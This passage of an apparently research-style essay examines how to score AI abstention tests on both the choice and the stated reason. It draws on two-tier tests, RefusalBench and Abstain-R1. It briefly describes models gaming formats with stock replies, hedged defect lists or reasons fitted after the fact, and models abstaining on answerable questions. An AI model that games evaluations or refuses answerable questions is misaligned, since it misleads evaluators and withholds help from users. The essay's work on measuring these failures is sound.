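Science teachers faced the same problem long before language models, since a student can reach the right answer through a misconception. Chu, Chandrasegaran and Treagust (2018), in *Comparing two types of diagnostic items to evaluate understanding*, credit Tamir with adding space for a written justification to multiple-choice items in 1971. Treagust and others later developed the two-tier test, in which students choose an answer and then, instead of writing a justification, choose from five or six reasons. The wrong reasons are based on common misconceptions.

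Chu and colleagues compared the two formats using 18 items on heat and temperature. In a Singapore school, 173 students aged 13 and 14 wrote their reasons, and 143 others chose from a menu. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Idea tested | Written reasons: right answer | Written reasons: answer and reason right | Menu: right answer | Menu: answer and reason right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
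| Boiling point depends on pressure | 24 | 0 | 52 | 25 |
| Heat flows from hotter to colder bodies | 68 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| A popsicle's ice and stick reach the same temperature | 20 | 11 | 15 | 5 |
| No net heat flows between bodies at the same temperature | 42 | 9 | 64 | 4 |

Answer accuracy greatly overstated what these students could explain. On the second-row question, about heat flow, about 70% of each group chose the right answer, but at most 4% also gave the right reason.

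The menu of reasons also seems to have given students hints. On five questions about boiling, at most 2% of students who wrote their own reasons got both the answer and the reason right, compared with 10–25% of those who had a menu. Chu and colleagues suggest that the listed reasons helped. The list may also have helped students choose the answer. On the question about boiling point and pressure, 52% of the menu group answered correctly, compared with 24% of the other group. The groups had similar exam results, but differences between them could still explain part of this gap.

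About a quarter of the written reasons for the boiling questions were impossible to analyse, because students had repeated the question or written something irrelevant.

### Scoring the two tiers

Pair scoring gives a point only if the answer and the reason are both right, while separate scoring gives a point for each one that is right. With five answers and five reasons to choose from, random guessing earns an average of 4% of the available points under pair scoring and 20% under separate scoring.

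Xiao, Han and colleagues examined this choice using a test of scientific reasoning taken by four very different populations. Pair scoring suppresses false positives from lucky guesses, but it hides the progress of students who have only one part right. Separate scoring records a middle level but rewards guessing, and it gives one point whether a student knows only the answer or only the reason. On the item with the missing speed, it would give one point both to a model that abstains because trains are often late and to one that notices that the speed is missing, assumes 60 km/h and picks 11:00.

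No scoring method fitted best for every population and item design. Xiao and colleagues therefore proposed a three-step process for building a mixed scoring model for each test or population. They also confirmed earlier findings that explaining an answer is harder than knowing it.

The 4% chance of guessing a pair assumes that the two guesses are independent, which they often aren't. Chu and colleagues describe a study by Griffard and Wandersee in which six pre-medical students worked through four two-tier items on photosynthesis. The students treated the menu of reasons as a separate multiple-choice question and picked the option that followed logically from their first answer. None of them looked for their own reason. Griffard and Wandersee suggested that the items measured test-taking skill more than knowledge. Six students are too few to show how common this is, and Chu and colleagues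 object that the items were written for secondary schools.

The same strategy could still produce many lucky passes in a test of abstention. Suppose the item with the missing speed offers five reasons, but only "the question gives no speed" and "trains are often late" fit a decision to abstain. A model that always abstains and picks randomly between those two gets both tiers right half the time. If all five reasons fit abstaining, its success rate falls to 20%.

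### Three ways to ask a model for its reason

A test for models can use a menu, ask for free text, or require a verdict on each option.

| Format | Cost | What it gives away | How a model can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason menu | Writing plausible wrong reasons for every item, though a program can grade the choices | The right reason, which the model only has to recognise | Picking whatever reason fits its choice |
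| Free text | Having a person or an LLM judge read every response | Little about the defect, though the request can change the choice | Writing vaguely, or listing many possible defects |
| Verdict on each option | Longer responses, and a reference verdict for every option | That any of the options may be wrong | Labelling the options to match a choice it has already made |

A menu of reasons that includes "the question gives no speed" reveals the gap to a model that hadn't noticed it. A tester can keep this hint from affecting the model's choice by recording the choice before showing the menu. However, the model may then work backwards from its choice to a reason, as the pre-medical students did.

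Asking for free text can also change the model's choice. In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite made far fewer invalid choices when the prompt asked for an explanation. A test that requires explanations may therefore overstate how well a model abstains without one. Free text also lets a model hedge by writing that the question "may lack the speed, the route or the number of stops". That list includes the right fact but doesn't show that the model knows which one matters.

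Verdicts on each option can separate the grounds for abstaining without any reading of prose. The three train items call for different patterns:

| Item | 10:00 | 10:30 | 11:00 | 12:00 | Right response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed-stated | Ruled out | Ruled out | Correct | Ruled out | 11:00 |
| Answer-deleted | Ruled out | Ruled out | Not in the list | Ruled out | None of the above |
| Speed-missing | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Cannot be determined |

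A program can compare these labels with the reference and with the model's final choice. The format needs another label, such as "can't tell", for when the model doesn't know whether an option is right. Otherwise, the labels don't distinguish the model's ignorance from a missing fact. If only labels are required, a model that habitually chooses "none of the above" can mark every option as ruled out. Requiring a short reason for each label makes this harder, provided that the grader rejects circular reasons such as "10:00 is wrong because the train doesn't arrive then".

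### How often right answers come with wrong reasons

In *Rethinking MCQ Benchmarks*, Zhang and Nguyen tested whether models could both choose and justify their answers. They ran 21 models from Anthropic, Mistral and Meta on 448 GPQA questions and 500 exam-style questions about Amazon's cloud service, AWS. Neither set tests abstention, so the results concern answering in general.

The prompt stated that models would be graded on their reasoning as well as their answer. For conceptual questions, it asked them to explain why they chose one option and rejected the others. An LLM judge compared each explanation with the official one. The table gives, in percent, joint accuracy over all questions and justification accuracy over correctly answered questions.

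| Model | GPQA answer accuracy | GPQA joint accuracy | GPQA justification accuracy | AWS answer accuracy | AWS joint accuracy | AWS justification accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62.3 | 51.1 | 82 | 83.8 | 74.4 | 89 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 | 54.0 | 43.8 | 81 | 88.8 | 72.2 | 81 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 49.1 | 30.1 | 61 | 74.0 | 55.2 | 75 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 48.9 | 22.5 | 46 | 70.4 | 25.0 | 36 |
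| Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 4.0 | 19 | 42.8 | 12.2 | 29 |

(The GPQA justification figures here are joint accuracy divided by answer accuracy, because two columns of the published figures appear to be swapped.)

Requiring a good explanation changed the ranking of some models. Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 chose the right AWS answer more often than Claude Sonnet 4, but had a lower joint accuracy. On GPQA, Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same answer accuracy, but their joint accuracy differed by more than 7 points.

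Zhang and Nguyen emphasise the drop from answer accuracy to joint accuracy, which ranged from about 9 to 45 percentage points. The drop can make a weak model look better than it is, because it doesn't account for how many answers the model got right. Mistral Small and Claude Sonnet 3.5 v1 both lost about 14 points on GPQA, but Mistral Small started at 27.5% and Claude at 52.9%, so the judge rejected about half of Mistral Small's explanations for right answers and about a quarter of Claude's.

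Some rejected explanations show that the model chose the correct answer by luck. On a chemistry question about the number of oxygen atoms in a reaction's product, a model named the wrong product, which happened to have the same number of oxygen atoms as the right one. In other cases, a model calculated a result that wasn't among the options and picked the closest one.

Other explanations may have failed because of how the models wrote them. The prompt limited reasoning to four or five sentences, which leaves little room to discuss every option. When Zhang and Nguyen added five worked examples with reasoning, Llama 3.3 70B's gap on GPQA fell from 26.3 to 19.9 points, while its answer accuracy rose by only 0.9 points. The examples may have taught the model what a full explanation should contain rather than more science. With the same examples, however, Mistral Small's gap widened.

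Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways* *Questions Are Asked?*, used human graders instead. They tested five models on 300 school mathematics problems and 300 problems that require deductions from short lists of facts. Most of the study also concerns answering in general, but one condition removes the right answer from every item and makes "Something else" the key. The graders counted reasoning as right only if every step was right. These are the results for that condition, over all items, in percent:

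| Model | Mathematics: right choice | Mathematics: right reasoning | Deduction: right choice | Deduction: right reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.67 | 92.67 | 83.67 | 41.81 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.67 | 80.00 | 10.67 | 37.67 |
| Llama3 8B | 19.00 | 76.67 | 21.00 | 48.00 |
| Gemma 7B | 2.00 | 54.00 | 0.00 | 0.67 |
| Llama3.2 1B | 5.33 | 42.00 | 23.67 | 17.33 |

When the right number was missing from the list, GPT-3.5 reasoned correctly on 80% of the mathematics problems but chose "Something else" on only 16.67%, so on at least 63% of them it had the right reasoning and made the wrong choice. When the right number was always in the list, its reasoning was about as accurate (80.67%), and it chose correctly 83.67% of the time. Song and colleagues found that models often picked the number closest to their own result, and that some kept recalculating to try to match an option. GPT-3.5 chose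 correctly more often, 32.33% of the time, when the last option read "None of the above" instead of "Something else".

GPT-4o made the opposite mistake on the deduction problems. It chose "Something else" on 83.67% of them but reasoned correctly on only 41.81%, so at least half of the choices that answer accuracy would count as correct abstentions had faulty reasoning behind them. As with a miscalculated arrival time, a wrong deduction can lead to "Something else" when its result isn't in the list.

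The reasoning scores cover only part of what would justify abstaining. A model that correctly calculates 11:00 and then picks 12:00 seems to get credit for its reasoning, although it never shows that the list has no valid option. The grading is also hard to check. Three trained students graded the responses, with one student assigned to each model, and the first author spot-checked their work. The study gives no figure for agreement between graders, so a strict or lenient grader could account for some of the differences between models.

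### Reference reasons and partial credit

A grader needs a standard to compare a model's reasons with. If the designer made the item unanswerable by changing an existing one, the original solution provides part of that standard. It still gives the derivation if the designer deleted the correct option, 11:00, and it shows which fact is missing if the designer deleted the speed. But a model may find a gap that the designer overlooked, such as whether the train stops on the way, so the rubric should accept any missing fact that passes the tests above.

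A written grading rule can also be weaker than a study's description of it. Zhang and Nguyen say their method requires a justification for each option, but their GPQA rubric doesn't require models to explain why wrong numerical options are wrong. For conceptual questions, it requires models to refute key wrong statements only where the official explanation covers them. These requirements may be enough when a derivation establishes the answer, but a model that justifies "none of the above" by elimination has to refute every option.

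Partial credit can record how far a model got. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) proposes tests in which models explain their choices. In one example, a model asked what heat, light and sound are all forms of picks "fuel", but correctly names "energy" in its explanation. Balepur and colleagues want graders to consider whether an explanation is factual, is plausible and supports the chosen answer. An explanation can meet all three criteria even if it did not cause the choice.

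How graders treat incomplete reasons can change a result considerably. The popsicle question in Chu and colleagues' study asks about the temperatures of the ice and the wooden stick after a long time in a freezer. To give a full explanation, students had to say that the two were in thermal equilibrium. The grading guide classed "They are cooled evenly and, therefore, must be at the same temperature" as incomplete. No student gave a full explanation, yet 11% were credited with both a right answer and a right reason, so the graders apparently accepted incomplete ones. This leniency may partly explain why the popsicle question was one of only two, out of 18, on which students scored higher by a statistically significant margin when they wrote their reasons than when they chose them from a menu.

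On the speed-missing item, a grader faces the same decision when the reason given is "the speed is missing" without the two completions. This reason names the right fact, so it deserves more credit than a remark about late trains, but it doesn't show why the speed matters. Instead of a single average, a study can report how many reasons name the fact and how many also show that it matters.

### Whether LLM judges can recognise a bad reason

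Zhang and Nguyen used Claude Sonnet 4 to grade GPQA explanations and Claude Sonnet 3.7 to grade AWS ones, and both were also among the tested models. The three newest Claude Sonnet models had the smallest drops on both sets, which could reflect better explanations or a judge's bias toward familiar writing. Claude Haiku 3.5 lost 34.6 points on AWS, so the grading didn't favour every Anthropic model. A majority vote over three runs reduces random variation but can't remove a consistent bias. The study reports no comparison with human graders.

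Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested whether ten models could recognise defects in reasons that they had written themselves. A model might first write a right answer with a deliberately wrong reason. The researchers then showed it the response and asked whether it combined a right answer with wrong reasoning. Converted from the study's chance-corrected scores, the average results were as follows:

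| What the model had to write | Recognised as such |
|---|---|
| Right answer, right reason | 83% |
| Right answer, wrong reason | 79% |
| Wrong answer, wrong reason | 90% |
| Right answer, incomplete reason | 46% |

If these figures are a fair guide, a judge would often accept "the speed is missing" as a complete reason. But the result for incomplete reasons is hard to interpret, because some of those reasons may have been complete. The instructions gave an example in which 11 is the prime number among 9, 10, 11 and 12 because it isn't divisible by 2 or 3. This reason is sufficient, since every non-prime number from 4 to 24 is divisible by 2 or 3, but Mancoridis and Hitzig consider it incomplete because it doesn't rule out divisibility by 5. A model that didn't call such a reason incomplete would lose credit for a correct judgment.

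The high scores are no more reliable, because "yes" was the expected reply in all four tests and a model that always said yes would have scored 100%. GPT-4o did score 100% on wrong reasons for right answers, but the test doesn't distinguish detecting the errors from tending to agree, as Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge. Reporting H without F has the same problem. To check a judge, a tester needs to know how often it rejects bad reasons and how often it rejects good ones.

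A judge that agrees with itself may still be wrong. In a medical comparison, the models whose later judgements better matched what they had set out to write also repeated more mistakes confirmed by doctors.

Persuasive writing makes errors harder to catch. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked raters to decide whether a model's answer was right, with and without its justification. On 40 competition mathematics problems, 19 undergraduates judged the answers correctly 83.6% of the time without the justification and 80.9% with it. When three LLM raters replied without reasoning first, justifications raised their accuracy from 55.0% to 84.8%.

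With the justification available, the LLM raters' agreement with the students was 0.50 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This is closer to moderate agreement, though Zhu and colleagues call it high. If both groups accept about half the answers, a kappa of 0.50 means they disagree on about one answer in four.

The researchers also followed a small model, Tulu3.1-8B, through its training. LLM raters who saw only the model's answers to school mathematics problems accepted some wrong ones. When also shown the justification, the raters caught 71.7% of these errors after the model had trained on example responses, and 60.2% after it had trained further on people's preferences between responses. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes wrong answers look more convincing. But the errors left after each stage differ, so those that remained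 later may have been harder to spot.

Stronger models' justifications tended to be less useful to raters for telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewriting the justifications in a simpler, more structured or more professional style didn't reliably help. For factual questions, adding the results of a fact check by a stronger model helped for all three models tested.

These experiments measure whether raters can judge answers rather than whether they can grade reasons, and the raters had no reference solution. A judge with a reference should be harder to mislead. The content requirements also give a grader specific claims to check. For example, a grader can verify "at 60 km/h it arrives at 11:00, and at 40 km/h at 12:00" with two divisions, but can't check a fluent paragraph about the uncertainties of rail travel in the same way, even if it sounds convincing.

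## Scoring the choice and the justification together

Once a grader has judged a model's reasons, a tester can combine those judgements with the model's choices. On unanswerable items this takes three numbers. One is the correct-abstention rate, H. R, the justification accuracy among abstentions, is the share of those abstentions that come with the right reason. J, the joint accuracy, is the share of all unanswerable items on which the model both abstains and gives the right reason. It follows that

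J = H × R.

The next table shows the scores of four hypothetical models on 100 unanswerable items about trains, 70 of which leave out the speed. F comes from a separate set of answerable items.

| Model | Abstentions | Right reasons | H | R | J | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | 80 | 68 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Poor reasons | 80 | 20 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Rarely abstains | 10 | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
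| Stock reply | 100 | 70 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 1.00 |

The model with good reasons and the model with poor reasons have the same H and F, so no score based on their choices alone can separate them. Their joint accuracies differ by 48 points.

R overstates how well the model that rarely abstains performs. That model abstains only where the defect is obvious, so its reasons are nearly always right, and R leaves out the 90 items on which it made an invalid choice. The model with the stock reply has the highest J. It answers every item with "cannot be determined, because the question gives no speed", which happens to be right for 70 of them. Only its F shows that it gives the same reply when the question does state the speed, so a study needs to report F alongside H, R and J.

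Some studies compute justification accuracy over all unanswerable items instead of over abstentions. That figure also counts responses that note the missing speed but then pick 11:00, so multiplying it by H does not give J. As with dual accuracy, researchers have to match the results item by item to calculate J.

### Two earlier tests

In Visual Commonsense Reasoning, a 2019 test by Zellers and colleagues, a model picks one of four answers to a question about a film still, then the best of four rationales. The test scores the answer and the rationale separately, and also gives a joint score that requires both to be right. Random guessing gets both right one time in 16. Every question has a valid answer, however, so a model never needs to abstain.

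FEVER, a fact-checking test that Thorne and colleagues published in 2018, includes abstention. A system reads Wikipedia and labels each claim "supported", "refuted" or "not enough info". Under the test's main score, "supported" and "refuted" count only if the system also supplies the right evidence. "Not enough info" requires no evidence because there is no sentence to cite, so the score doesn't check why the system abstained. A system with a broken search tool would find nothing, label every claim "not enough info", and get full credit for the claims that lack evidence.

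### A test with a code for each defect

Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, check the abstaining reply as well. Their test is for models that answer questions from supplied passages. If a defect prevents a reliable answer, the model must reply with only a code that names the defect. The test covers six defects:

| Defect | Example |
|---|---|
| Ambiguity | The question asks for the weight of "the bat", and the passage mentions an animal and a baseball bat |
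| Contradiction | The passage puts revenue at both $10 million and $12 million |
| Missing information | The question asks who the chief executive is, and the passage describes only the company's products |
| False premise | The question asks why the company's Mars division failed, and there is no such division |
| Granularity mismatch | The question asks for the average salary, and the passage gives the pay of two employees out of fifty |
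| Epistemic mismatch | The question asks whether a share is a good investment, and the passage gives only its price |

RefusalBench-NQ, the single-passage version, started from 100 questions that all the researchers' frontier models had answered correctly. Language models then inserted defects into the questions or passages, following 176 written instructions. The stronger defects make a question unanswerable, but the mild ones leave it answerable, so items with mild defects provide an F. An item entered the test only if four language models all approved it. An expert checked 180 of the approved items and passed 93.1% of them.

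The study calls J "refusal accuracy" and R "category accuracy". These are the results for six of the nine frontier models, in percent, with R calculated as J divided by H:

| Model | H | R | J | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.1 | 82 | 73.0 | 32.2 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 89.0 | 76 | 67.5 | 33.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.9 | 69 | 62.3 | 36.7 |
| o4-mini | 78.5 | 66 | 52.0 | 17.8 |
| GPT-4o | 95.7 | 54 | 51.8 | 62.8 |
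| GPT-4.1 | 85.0 | 54 | 46.3 | 25.5 |

The two Claude models and DeepSeek-R1 abstained almost equally often on unanswerable items, but their joint accuracies differ by up to 11 points. GPT-4o had the highest H and named the wrong defect in nearly half of its correct abstentions. It also abstained on 62.8% of the answerable items. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that detecting a defect and categorising it are separate skills. (The models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures say little about how well current models do.)

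Their measure of detection, an F1 score that combines H with abstention precision, is weaker than their measure of categorisation. Judging from the published response shares, only about 22% of the scored items were answerable, so false abstentions barely lower the F1. By my rough estimate, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 would both score about 0.90, although GPT-4o's F is almost twice as high. A program that always abstained would score about 0.88.

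### Which defects the models named

A confusion matrix shows how often models gave each reply to each kind of item. The study reports averaged matrices, and their figures match the average for the nine frontier models. The next table condenses the matrix for RefusalBench-NQ, in percent.

| Actual defect | Abstained (H) | Named the right defect (J) | Named missing information | Right among abstentions (R) |
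|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 88.5 | 88.1 | 88.1 | 99.5 |
| Contradiction | 87.7 | 82.7 | 2.2 | 94.3 |
| False premise | 95.7 | 53.2 | 40.2 | 55.6 |
| Epistemic mismatch | 90.5 | 49.5 | 35.5 | 54.7 |
| Ambiguity | 49.9 | 31.4 | 12.8 | 62.9 |
| Granularity mismatch | 94.3 | 7.6 | 81.9 | 8.1 |
| All six, weighted equally | 84.4 | 52.1 | 43.5 | 61.7 |

Out of every 100 items with a granularity mismatch, the models answered about six and abstained on the other 94. They justified the abstention by naming missing information on 82, the right defect on eight, and some other defect on the rest. Answer accuracy would count all 94 abstentions as correct. The models failed differently on ambiguous items, answering half of them as if nothing were wrong.

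Across the six defects, the models abstained on about 84% of the unanswerable items, but they both abstained and named the right defect on only about 52%. The joint accuracies the study reports for the nine models average 58% rather than 52%, presumably because the scored items did not contain the six defects in equal numbers.

Some of the wrong labels are defensible. If a passage gives the salaries of only two employees out of fifty, the other 48 are missing, so "missing information" accurately describes the problem. Under the prompt's rules, however, the missing-information code applied only to facts that were entirely absent, and models were supposed to prefer the granularity code where both might apply. A model that ignored these rules failed to follow instructions but may have understood the defect. Accepting either code for both of these defects would raise average joint accuracy from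 52% to about 66%, but models would still have given the wrong reason for more than a fifth of their abstentions.

The way the researchers filtered the items could also have affected the ranking. The four models that approved the items, Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o and Amazon's Nova Pro, were also among the models tested. They had to judge, among other things, whether a system that abstained would do so for the intended reason. Claude Sonnet 4 was the strictest of the four and later had the highest joint accuracy, perhaps partly because the filter had removed items on which it disagreed with the key. GPT-4o and Nova Pro approved every granularity item in the test but never named that defect when they were tested. Their approval meant little, however, because they approved nearly every item they reviewed.

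Splitting joint accuracy J into H and R helps explain why scores fell on the harder version, RefusalBench-GaRAGe, which supplies ten passages per question. Claude Sonnet 4's joint accuracy fell from 73.0% to 36.1%, mostly because it abstained less often. Its H dropped from 89.1% to 53.0%, and its R from 82% to 68%. GPT-4o's H barely changed, and it overtook Claude Sonnet 4 with a joint accuracy of 39.9%, but it also abstained on 89.1% of the answerable questions, compared with 26.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

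Claude Sonnet 4's joint accuracy on the single-passage version rose or fell by only about one point when the model could use up to 4,096 tokens (word fragments) to reason before replying.

### Applying the codes to multiple choice

RefusalBench uses open questions, so the model has no answer options, only a fixed list of codes for abstaining. Its measures, its confusion matrix and its use of mild defects that leave an item answerable work equally well on multiple-choice items. The mild defects test whether a model abstains over any problem, however small.

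The rates may differ in a multiple-choice test. On the speed-missing item, the listed times could lead a model to assume a speed or to state that several times are possible. RefusalBench also has no counterpart to the answer-deleted item, where the question is sound but the correct option is missing, so a multiple-choice version would need a code for that fault.

A code also records the choice and the reason in a single reply, so it hides one of the four combinations, a wrong choice with a correct reason. A model that notices the missing speed, assumes 60 km/h and picks 11:00 looks the same as one that never noticed the gap. On the mathematics problems in Song and colleagues' study, a code would have hidden many of GPT-3.5's correct derivations. A tester has to ask for a reason whatever the model chooses to see such cases.

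The codes could become answer options. The train item might list its four times, followed by "cannot be determined: a fact is missing", "cannot be determined: the facts conflict" and "none of the above". A program could then grade both the choice and the reason from one letter. But a model that picks a letter at random would abstain on 43% of the items, compared with 20% if one of five options were an abstention. It would get the right reason on 14%. Extra abstention options therefore raise both H and F for a model that guesses, so these rates are not comparable with those from a test with only one such option.

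### Correcting the reasons for chance

A model that abstains and then picks a reason at random from a menu of m will be right one time in m. With six equally likely defects, its R is about 17%, and its J is about 17% of its H.

A model can score higher by always giving the most common reason. If 70 of 100 unanswerable items lack the speed, a model that always says "the question gives no speed" gets an R of 70% without reading the questions. A study should report this majority baseline, the share of items with the most common defect, next to R and J.

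Some models score below the majority baseline on RefusalBench-GaRAGe. Of the benchmark's 1,056 unanswerable items, 350 have a false premise. A program that returned the false-premise code for every item would have a joint accuracy of 33%, higher than Amazon's Nova Premier (27.9%), GPT-4.1 (27.8%) and o4-mini (26.2%). The program would also abstain on every answerable question, while these three models abstained on 21–33% of them. The models are clearly more useful than the program, but they rank below it on J alone.

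Cohen's kappa corrects for a model's preferred reasons as well as for the mix of defects. If p_o is the share of reasons that match the key, and p_e is the share that would match by chance given how often each reason occurs in the key and in the model's replies, then

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Suppose two models abstain on the same 100 items, 80 with a missing speed and 20 with two conflicting speeds. The first model always reports a missing speed, so it gives the right reason 80% of the time. Chance agreement is also 80%, so its kappa is 0. The second model correctly reports 65 of the missing speeds and 15 of the conflicts, and mistakes each of the rest for the other problem. It also gives the right reason 80% of the time, but it reports a missing speed on 70 items and a conflict on 30. Chance agreement is therefore (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 0.62, and its kappa is 0.18/0.38, or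 about 0.47.

For the averaged RefusalBench-NQ matrix, with the six defects weighted equally, R is 0.62, chance agreement is about 0.17 and kappa is about 0.54. The models' reasons are therefore far better than guesses but well short of reliable. Kappa shares R's limitation of covering only the items on which the model abstained.

A single kappa still hides which reasons a reader can trust. For that, a study should report, for each defect, how often models name it when it is present and how often they name it when it is not:

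| Reason given | Item has this defect | Item has another defect | Item is answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 88.1% | 34.5% | 21.0% |
| Contradiction | 82.7% | 1.1% | 2.2% |
| False premise | 53.2% | 2.0% | 8.8% |

Missing information has the highest joint accuracy of the six defects, but the models also gave that reason for about a third of the items with other defects. On a test with equal numbers of each defect and no answerable items, models would be right 34% of the time when they reported missing information and 94% of the time when they reported a contradiction. Reporting a contradiction is therefore much better evidence that a model understood the item than reporting missing information is. Some of the defect labels that models gave to answerable items may have a real basis, because those items contain mild defects.

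Free-text reasons have no fixed m. A lenient grader can accept a vague reason, such as "the problem does not give enough information", on many items. A tester can estimate the chance level as the pass rate when that stock sentence is graded on every item, or when each of the model's reasons is graded against the reference for a different item.

### Training a model on both parts

In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) use joint scores to train a model as well as to test it. When a question is unanswerable, their prompt tells the model to write "I don't know" and then add a clarification, which either asks for the missing information or explains why the model cannot answer. They call H "U-Ref", J "U-Clar", R "conditional U-Clar" and F "A-FU".

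They started with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and first trained it on about 4,600 worked examples that DeepSeek-V3 had written. Then they used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many replies and training favours those that earn more reward. Apart from a point for the right format, the rewards are:

| Question | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable | Right answer | 1 |
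| Answerable | Wrong answer | 0 |
| Answerable | "I don't know" | −1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with the right clarification | 0.3 + 0.7 = 1 |
| Unanswerable | "I don't know" with a wrong clarification or none | 0.3 |
| Unanswerable | Any answer | 0 |

This split makes unexplained abstention less attractive, so a model that cannot name the defect in a question needs stronger evidence that there is one before it abstains. Suppose a model assigns probability q to a question being unanswerable, and is sure to answer correctly if it is answerable. Answering then earns 1 − q on average. Abstaining with the right clarification earns q − (1 − q), which is better when q is above 0.67. Abstaining without it earns 0.3q − (1 − q), which is better only when q is above 0.87.

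The researchers tested the trained model, Abstain-R1, on about 2,900 questions taken mostly from AbstentionBench's sources, with o4-mini as the LLM judge of clarifications. These are the results, in percent:

| Model | H | R | J | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B (before training) | 9.4 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 18.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 33.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 56.9 | 54.0 | 30.7 | 11.5 |
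| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2 | 89.1 | 46.5 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 58.4 | 85.8 | 50.1 | 10.9 |
| Abstain-R1 | 68.1 | 80.9 | 55.1 | 20.4 |

Before training, the small model abstained more often on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. After training, it had the highest joint accuracy in the table, ahead of far larger models.

Abstain-R1's lead over DeepSeek-V3 is due in large part to its abstaining more readily. The gap between H and F is 47.7 points for Abstain-R1 and 47.5 for DeepSeek-V3, so the two are about equally good at distinguishing the kinds of question. When Abstain-R1 abstains, its reasons are slightly less often right than DeepSeek-V3's. Both DeepSeek models may have an advantage because DeepSeek-V3 wrote the reference clarifications. Abstain-R1 may have one too, because it was trained on DeepSeek-V3's examples.

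The results on the medical questions show how misleading R can be. DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 14% of the unanswerable questions, and the judge accepted every reason it gave, so its R was 100%. Abstain-R1 abstained on 53% of the unanswerable questions and gave the right reason on 47% of them, counting those it didn't abstain on, so its R was 89%. R ranks DeepSeek-R1 higher, although it identified the problem in less than a third as many questions. DeepSeek-R1 also had a lower rate of false abstentions (1% against 11%).

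Averages over subjects can hide failures too. DeepSeek-V3 abstained on 72% of the unanswerable biology questions but gave an accepted reason on only 4%.

Variations in the training separate the effects of its parts:

| Version of the training | H | R | J | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 68.1 | 80.9 | 55.1 | 20.4 |
| No reward for the clarification | 64.5 | 78 | 50.2 | 17.2 |
| No penalty for false abstention | 82.4 | 77 | 63.8 | 36.2 |
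| Worked examples only | 51.9 | 71 | 37.0 | 17.3 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 65.1 | 13 | 8.5 | 12.5 |

The reward for clarifications raised R by only about three points. Most of the model's ability to give a reason came from the worked examples. Dropping the penalty for false abstention gave a higher joint accuracy (J) than the full method, so a developer who aimed only for a high J would have chosen that version, even though it abstained on more than a third of the answerable questions.

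During training, a small verifier model judged the clarifications instead of o4-mini. The two judges agreed on 74.5% of 821 clarifications, which Liang and colleagues call substantial. But because both accepted most clarifications, they would have agreed on 60% by chance, and kappa is only about 0.36. On mathematics problems from SUM, the dataset used for reinforcement learning, the verifier rejected 94 of the 153 clarifications that o4-mini accepted, and kappa is about 0.10. The researchers present this strictness as a safeguard, since the verifier accepted only two clarifications that o4-mini rejected. However, the strictness also meant that training withheld the 0.7 portion of the reward from many clarifications that were probably right, which may be why that portion achieved so little.

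O4-mini, the judge used for the final scores, was more reliable. Two people rated 100 clarifications, half of which o4-mini had accepted, and settled their few disagreements by discussion. O4-mini's verdicts matched theirs on 86 (kappa = 0.72). It seems to have erred mostly by rejecting clarifications that the raters found reasonable, so the true values of R and J may be somewhat higher than the published ones.

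Abstain-R1's multiple-choice results cover only the choice. The researchers tested the model on Madhusudhan and colleagues' Abstain-QA, which has no reference reasons, after removing the "I don't know" option. Training raised H from 30.0% to 40.1% and F from 15.3% to 16.8%. H rose most on questions about well-known and obscure entities, from 35.8% to 60.6%. It rose from 39.7% to 45.5% on the Carnatic music questions and fell from 15.0% to 14.6% on the MMLU questions.

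### Sound abstentions with poor explanations

Joint scoring can be unfair to a model that abstains for a good reason but explains it badly. People often recognise that something is wrong with a question before they can say what. Xiao and colleagues found that explaining an answer is harder than knowing it, which suggests that students lose marks in the same way.

There is good evidence that this happens to models. The version of Abstain-R1 trained only by reinforcement learning had a joint accuracy of 8.5%, but it abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions and 12.5% of answerable ones, a wider gap than the fully trained model's. Its choices clearly depended on something that differs between the two kinds of question, even though it almost never described the defect acceptably.

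Joint accuracy can also be low because the prompt doesn't show what kind of explanation the test expects. Liang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B five worked examples, one of which was an unanswerable question with a clarification. The model's H barely changed, from 47.2% to 45.9%, but its J rose from 2.3% to 36.7%, which raised its R from 5% to 80%. Five examples are unlikely to have taught the model to understand so many new defects, so most of its earlier failures were probably failures to explain them. Llama 3.1-8B's R of exactly 0 seems to have the same cause, since even stock reasons should sometimes have matched.

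These cases are a reason to interpret J carefully, but not to drop it. If a model abstains on the speed-missing item and explains that trains are often late, that explanation is evidence against a principled abstention. If it writes only "I don't know", a grader can't tell whether the abstention was principled. Graders can record wrong, vague and absent reasons separately, and testers can show models an example of a full explanation before scoring them. A low J is then less likely to be due to the format.

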